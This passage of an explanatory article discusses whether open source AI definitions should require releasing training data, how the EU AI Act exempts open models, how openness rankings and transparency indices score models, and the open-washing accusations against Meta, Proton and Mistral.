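The legal argument does not show that the data is unnecessary. OSI's FAQ includes "all legally shareable data" in the preferred form, and if people need the data when the law allows sharing, they still need it when the law forbids sharing. Similarly, if a software company cannot publish part of a program's source code because a supplier owns it, the program as a whole isn't open source, even though the company has a good reason for withholding the code. OSI's case for the exception therefore depends mainly on its consequences, meaning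 which AI systems could exist as open source and who would benefit from them.

### A hospital model

Suppose a hospital trains a model on its patients' records to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It publishes the weights and all the code under free terms, but privacy law prevents it from publishing the records. Instead, it describes every field, how staff collected the data and how they decided which patients had sepsis. OSI has cases like this in mind. According to its FAQ, the description should let another hospital create a dataset with the same structure from its own patients.

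A second hospital could run the released model, train it further on local records, or use the same code to train a new one from scratch. It might well prefer its own data to the original records, because its patients may be older or have different illnesses. For this kind of modification, the description and code are close to what the hospital would choose to have.

Suppose the model often misses sepsis in patients with kidney disease. Staff at the first hospital may have entered the wrong diagnosis for many of these patients, or the records may have included too few such patients. A description of the data might reveal a shortage, but not errors that the first hospital never noticed. The second hospital could add correct examples and see whether predictions improved, but it could not find the faulty records, remove them and measure the effect. Even if a model rebuilt on local data did not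 have the problem, the hospital would not know whether the original records had been wrong or its own patients were different.

It is also unclear whether the release meets the OSAID, because a skilled person could build an equivalent system only with access to thousands of similar patients. ADMIN Magazine's *Open Source AI Definition Now Available* (2024) quotes Bdeir describing the test as rebuilding the system with "the same or similar data", but those words are not in version 1.0. The hospital's release would pass more easily if they were, and OSI evidently means it to pass.

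The Free Software Foundation would call a model nonfree if its training data were withheld, but it accepted in a 2024 statement that there can be valid moral reasons for withholding medical data, and that using such a model may be excusable. A participant in OSI's forum discussion *Training data access* similarly suggested that open source AI may not suit some contexts, and that OSI should derive its definition from the four freedoms instead of trying to fit every use.

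Hartman rejected this solution on the Debian mailing list, using spam filters as the example. A good filter learns from real spam and private mail, and the senders will never license those messages for redistribution. Hartman argued that free software had sometimes meant giving up convenient products but had never ruled out a whole type of software. Under a strict data rule, even a developer fully committed to freedom could not offer a competitive spam filter in Debian's main section.

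The critics are right about what the second hospital lacks, and a good reason for withholding the records does not help it find the fault. But Hartman identifies a real drawback of denying the label, since the hospital withholding them could not earn it however hard it tried. That drawback is much smaller when a developer could publish its data but prefers not to. The case for an exception is strong for patient records but weak for a company's own practice problems, and the OSAID does not clearly separate the two.

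### Is the definition too strict?

Other critics think the OSAID asks for too much. Developers have adapted Llama for many purposes without Meta's training code or a full account of its data. If the preferred form is whatever people use to modify a model, the weights and the code to run them would seem to be enough. OSI argues that people can modify models without the training data, but the same evidence suggests that they can also do so without the training code.

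OSI answers part of this in its FAQ. Open source software does not have to come with a compiler, because compilers follow common standards and a programmer can usually substitute another. Training code has no such standard, so OSI treats it as necessary for anyone who wants to build a new version of the system. That is a good reason to require the code for retraining, but most people who adapt Llama are not retraining it from scratch. OSI needs the wider claim that users should be able to study and rebuild a model, and once it makes that claim, the critics' case for the data becomes stronger too. (Changing the rule on code would not be enough for Llama in any case, since Meta's licence restricts how people may use it.)

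Hartman had a different worry about strictness, which was that requiring a detailed account of the data seemed to set a minimum standard of quality. Free software has never had to meet such a standard, and a program with badly documented build scripts still qualifies. But a hobbyist who shares a small model and all its data might fall short of the OSAID only because the notes on filtering are incomplete.

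### Where revision stands

OSI has discussed changes to the definition for more than a year. At the October 2025 All Things Open conference, the session *12 Months After OSAID v.1* (2025) was due to include an update on recommendations to the board for a new version. Stefano Maffulli, the executive director who had overseen version 1.0, left that month. When Duane O'Brien took over in April 2026, FOSS Force's *Duane O’Brien Takes OSI’s Hot Seat* (2026) described a community still concerned about the definition.

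In May 2026 the G7 governments published their own terms, which could narrow the dispute. Their most open category, "Open Source AI with Open Data", requires the full training data. Plain "Open Source AI" broadly follows the OSAID, but the Open Source Initiative explains that developers may withhold training data only where publishing it is legally or technically impossible. The hospital would still qualify, but the company guarding its practice problems would not. Critics who think the data is always part of the preferred form would still object to calling the hospital's model open source, but they would have a separate name for models that meet their standard.

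OSI began the Open Source AI Salons, a series of meetings on the OSAID's future, in Raleigh, North Carolina, on 21 October 2026, and scheduled another in Barcelona for 27 October. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) invites participants to help shape the definition but proposes no new wording. The meetings follow the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Version 1.0 was still the current text on OSI's website on 10 November, when OSI published a post about the first salon.

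The Open Source Initiative (OSI) also encouraged the Linux Foundation to submit OpenMDW, a licence written for AI models and the materials released with them, for approval. In OSI's *Linux’s 35th Anniversary and the Open Frontier* (2026), O'Brien writes that OSI still needs to find out whether the licences and processes it developed for software will work for AI. Approving OpenMDW would give developers standard terms but would not determine which data they have to publish.

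## Openness rankings and open washing

OSI does not certify AI systems, so a company can call a model open source after publishing little more than its weights. Critics call it open washing, by analogy with greenwashing, when a company markets a model as open or open source but does not release everything that label implies.

One benefit of calling a model open source is a better reputation. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) argue in *Rethinking open source generative AI* that the term makes a company look transparent and generous without exposing it to the scrutiny that full disclosure would bring. Journalists tend to repeat the term. When Meta launched Llama 3 in April 2024, both Wired and Fortune called the model open source in their headlines.

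### What the EU AI Act exempts

The EU AI Act adds a second reward by exempting open-source providers from some of its duties for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists three duties they can skip: keeping technical documentation for regulators, documenting the model for companies that build on it and, for providers outside the EU, appointing a representative there. To qualify, a provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the provider may not charge for any of this.

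None of these conditions requires releasing the training data. According to the European Commission's *Recital 104*, an open licence "does not necessarily reveal substantial information on the data set", so open-source providers must still publish a summary of the training content and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, writing about a draft of the Act, predicted heavy lobbying over how detailed that summary had to be.

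The Act is stricter about licences. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) says that a licence does not qualify if it limits people to non-commercial use or requires extra permission above a certain number of users. Meta's licence for Llama 3 requires a company to ask for a separate licence if it had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out. Kimi K3's revenue clause would probably disqualify its licence too. But the Commission accepts narrow restrictions that protect public safety or fundamental rights. BLOOM, whose licence bans a list of harmful uses, might therefore qualify for the exemption even though it fails the OSAID.

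The Commission also treats a demand for personal data as payment, unless the provider uses the data only to keep the model secure. This could be a problem for Apertus, which records its users through a gated download page.

Providers lose the exemption if their model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate is six operations per parameter per token. By that estimate, training the first 70-billion-parameter Apertus on 15 trillion tokens took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, and training Marin's 535-billion-parameter model, with 23 billion active, took about 2.5 × 10^24. The largest fully open models are still under the threshold, though Apertus is not far below it.

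The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems, but DLA Piper (2026) reports that those for general-purpose models remain in place. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of these models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 3, have until August 2027 to comply.

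### Fourteen features and a total

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, two language scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands, wanted a test that a company could not pass with a licence alone. They judge each model on 14 features in three groups:

- **Availability:** the source code, plus the data and weights for both the base model and the instruction-tuned version that people talk to.
- **Documentation:** the code documentation, a description of the architecture, a preprint, a peer-reviewed paper, a model card and a datasheet describing the training data.
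- **Access:** a packaged release, an API (a way for other programs to use the model) and the licences.

Each feature scores 1 if open, 0.5 if partial and 0 if closed, and every judgement links to public evidence. The total, out of 14, determines the model's rank.

A 2024 survey ranked the openness of 40 text generators whose developers called them open. OLMo, BloomZ (the instruction-tuned version of BLOOM) and LLM360's AmberChat ranked highest. Roughly the bottom third offered little beyond the weights, and models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Cohere and Mistral were all in the lower ranks. Most models in the bottom half came with only generic descriptions of their training data. Peer-reviewed papers had become rare, and companies increasingly announced models in blog posts with selected test results. Among six image generators, only Stable Diffusion was open enough for outsiders to examine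 properly.

In *Nature*, *Not all ‘open source’ AI models are actually open* (Gibney, 2024) printed the judgements on five of the 14 features for six of the models. The table below turns those judgements into points and adds an invented model.

| Model | Code | Training data | Weights | Preprint | API | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BloomZ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| OLMo | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
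| Mistral 7B-Instruct | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Orca 2 (Microsoft) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Gemma 7B Instruct (Google) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama 3 Instruct (Meta) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Invented model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The total scores separate BloomZ from Llama well enough, but the hypothetical model ties with Mistral 7B, and the two are very different for a researcher. The hypothetical model's developer published the code, data and weights, so outsiders could search the training text for leaked test questions or retrain the model without some of that text. Mistral withheld its data and got the same total with an API and a partial preprint.

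Counting the data twice would put the invented model ahead, 4 to 3. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse say they weighted the criteria equally for simplicity and transparency, and accept that other weightings may suit other purposes. In their full list, a peer-reviewed paper and a packaged release together count as much as both training datasets, which is hard to justify if the aim is to let outsiders investigate a model.

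Even a full mark for data needs checking. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse concede that they assessed training data fairly superficially and gave some developers credit for describing their data without sharing it.

### The European index in 2026

Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) relaunched their ranking in February 2025 as the European Open Source AI Index and now assess 15 features. Their list of text models, last updated on 27 August 2026, has more than 120 entries. YuLan-Mini, from the Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence in China, is first, followed by Apertus, BLOOMZ, Olmo 3 and Hugging Face's SmolLM3. OpenAI's GPT-OSS is about halfway down. Kimi K2.5, Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3 are in the bottom half, and Proton's assistant Lumo is last.

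Small differences in position mean little. Twelve consecutive entries from XVERSE to BitNet, including Mistral Large 3, are in reverse alphabetical order, so they are probably tied.

Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 rank a few places above that group. The Commission's licence test would reverse this order, because Mistral released Large 3 under Apache 2.0, while Meta's licence restricts large companies. The results differ because the index also scores documentation and other features. A company choosing a model to build a product on probably cares more about the licence.

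The index ranks LLM360's Crystal around 110th, below Mistral Large 3, while LLM360's Amber is seventh. Crystal's position is harder to explain because it appears to be CrystalCoder, a fully open model that passed OSI's volunteer test. The assessors may have found much weaker documentation for Crystal, or the entry may be incomplete. Either way, a reader who relied on the ranking would miss one of the more open models on the list.

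### Classes and disclosure scores

The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, from March 2024, avoids the problem with totals by using cumulative classes. The lowest, Class III, requires the weights, the architecture and basic documentation such as a technical report. Class II adds the code for training, testing and running the model, and Class I adds the training data and a research paper. A developer has to complete one class before reaching the next, so a good API could not move Mistral 7B past Class III.

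Cumulative classes have the opposite weakness. The invented model comes with code, data and weights, but it would not reach even Class III without a technical report. The scheme works best when the lower classes contain only what people need to make use of the higher ones, and a report probably does not belong there.

The Open Source Initiative used the framework's list of components in an early draft of its *Open Source AI Definition*. The draft required information about the training data but made the datasets themselves optional, whereas the framework's top class requires them.

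The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they disclose, whether or not anyone can download it. One question in the 2025 edition asks how a company acquired its training data, for example by crawling the web, buying licences or using data from its own products. A company can earn the point by answering, without releasing any of the text. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gives Mistral 0 on this question, quoting its statement that "We do not communicate on our training datasets." A closed company that answered such questions fully could score higher than Mistral without releasing any weights.

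### Disclosure from one release to the next

Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, used 24 of the 2025 index's questions to examine whether developers keep up their disclosure from one model to the next. The questions cover only pretraining, including where the data came from, how developers processed it and how much computing power they used. The researchers audited 41 entries from 17 model families: 27 open-weight, and 14 that they class as open source or reproducible. An AI model, GPT-5.6, extracted the evidence and proposed scores, and both researchers then checked every one.

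| Group | Entries | Average out of 24 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight | 27 | 5.19 | 1–10 |
| Open source or reproducible | 14 | 16.07 | 14–18 |
| All | 41 | 8.90 | 1–18 |

The gap between the groups is unsurprising, because Islam and Zaman used the availability of code and data both to sort the models and to score some of the questions. The changes over time are more informative. Islam and Zaman compared each entry with the next in its family, making 24 comparisons across ten families. Scores fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. Later entries lost credit on 38 points and gained it on 28.

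DeepSeek's first three entries each scored 6, and later ones scored 5, 4 and then 3. Llama's score fell from 10 for the first version to 6 for Llama 2, then rose to 8 for Llama 3.1. Meta's report on the first Llama named its data sources and gave the share of each, but later reports did not. The Llama 3.1 report described data processing in more detail than the Llama 2 report, so the score rose even though readers still could not tell which sources the text came from.

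The same score can also reflect different disclosures. OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 both scored 17, but Olmo 3 gained credit for disclosing its web crawling, the subject areas in its data and its hardware. It lost credit for the computation used in the final run, the provider of the computing power and the model's dependence on other models. The first loss is surprising, since Ai2 published the number of chips and days for Olmo 3. However, the scoring gives no partial credit, and Islam and Zaman explain that some reports gave figures like these without enough detail about the method or the training stage.

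A later model lost credit if its data processing stayed the same but its report did not say so. A lost point therefore does not mean that the developer withdrew a document or became more secretive. Still, readers of the new report cannot tell whether the earlier description applies, and Islam and Zaman sensibly recommend that each report state which earlier descriptions still do.

The audit probably understates what outsiders can learn from fully open models. None of the 14 open source entries got credit for stating the mix of languages in its data, while two open-weight entries did. But anyone with the training text can measure the mix by running a language detector on it. No entry met the requirement on overlap between training data and test questions either, although researchers can look for that overlap themselves in Olmo's data. A developer's statement saves readers a lot of work, but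 with the data they can also check whether the statement is true.

BLOOM's openness rating depends heavily on the method used. It gets full marks in Nature's five columns and ranks third in the European index, but it has the lowest score in its group in this audit.

### Three accusations

Meta introduced Llama 2 as "the next generation of our open source large language model", and used similar words for Llama 3. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse found that Meta had shared scripts for running Llama 2 but no training code, and had described the pretraining data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. Users had to fill in a form to get the weights. Meta did not respond to Nature's request for comment on the ranking. When OSI adopted its definition of open source AI later that year, Meta said that it disagreed with the definition and that no single one existed.

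That is a fair reply to critics who object to the missing data, since people who have worked on open source for decades disagree about whether the data is necessary. It doesn't answer the objection to Llama's licence, which would remain even if Meta had published all of the training text. Developers of open source software have never been allowed to require large companies to get separate permission, and neither the OSAID nor the Commission's reading of the AI Act allows it for models.

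Proton, a European company known for private email, launched the assistant Lumo in July 2025. Proton advertised it with the line "my code is fully open source" and said this let anyone verify that the company never used customers' data for training. Dingemanse (2025) called Lumo the least open "open" assistant in the index. Proton replied that Lumo was a service using open models, including OLMo 2, rather than a model itself, and that its privacy policy listed those models.

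Proton is right that a ranking of models fits such a service badly, and Dingemanse accepts that Lumo might not belong in the index. But the only open code Dingemanse found was for the web and mobile apps. *Lumo*, a separate review by is it really FOSS?, also found no source code for the service itself. Proton had not published Lumo's standing instructions or the system that chooses which model answers a question. Proton's privacy promise is about what its servers do with a message, but the app code can only show what leaves a user's phone.

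The case against Mistral is weaker. When Mistral released its Mistral 3 family in December 2025, Liesenfeld (2025) accused it of open washing by conflating "open-weight" with "open-source". The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* records public weights and an Apache 2.0 licence but no information about the training data. However, Mistral AI's launch page, *Mistral 3*, accurately labels the large model "Open-weight", and its download page for a smaller model, *Ministral 3 3B Base 2512*, accurately calls Apache 2.0 an open-source licence.

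Mistral has used the stronger term "Open-Source models" elsewhere, on the help page in Stanford's transparency report, so the accusation has some basis. But much of Liesenfeld's complaint is that Mistral should have released its data, having recently signed a letter supporting open data. That may be right, but a company doesn't mislead anyone by withholding data if it calls its model open-weight.

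### Whether the charge requires intent

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse describe open washing as a strategy, which implies that companies do it on purpose. Their evidence shows that companies claim more openness than they provide and benefit from it, but not that they intend to mislead. Outsiders can rarely prove intent, so if the charge depended on it, almost any company could escape by saying that it understood "open" differently.

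It would also be unfair to accuse a developer of open washing whenever its release falls short of someone's preferred definition. Suppose the hospital with the sepsis model calls it open source because it believes the release meets the OSAID. Some critics would say the release isn't open source, but nobody who read the hospital's reasons for withholding the records would be misled about what they were getting.

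A better test is whether the label would lead people to expect access or permissions they do not have, on any established meaning of the term. Llama fails because of its licence, whatever one thinks about the data. Lumo fails because the public code covers only part of what Proton advertised, and the code on its servers is not public, whichever definition of open source is used. Mistral Large 3 passes where Mistral calls it open-weight. Calling it open source would be misleading under the OSAID, although some people would think an open licence on the weights was enough.

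The word "open" on its own is harder to judge because it has no comparable definition. Google told Nature that it calls Gemma "open" instead of "open source" because existing open-source concepts do not always fit AI. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse still include Gemma in their ranking because they cover any model whose developer calls it open. The label is a good reason to check what Google released, but it is not enough to show open washing.

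Intent matters more when deciding how much to blame a company, and the company's response to criticism is some evidence of its intent. Dingemanse reports that Mistral had earlier changed its wording from "open source" to "open weights". After Dingemanse criticized Lumo, Proton referred readers to its privacy policy, where it repeated that Lumo's code was open source.
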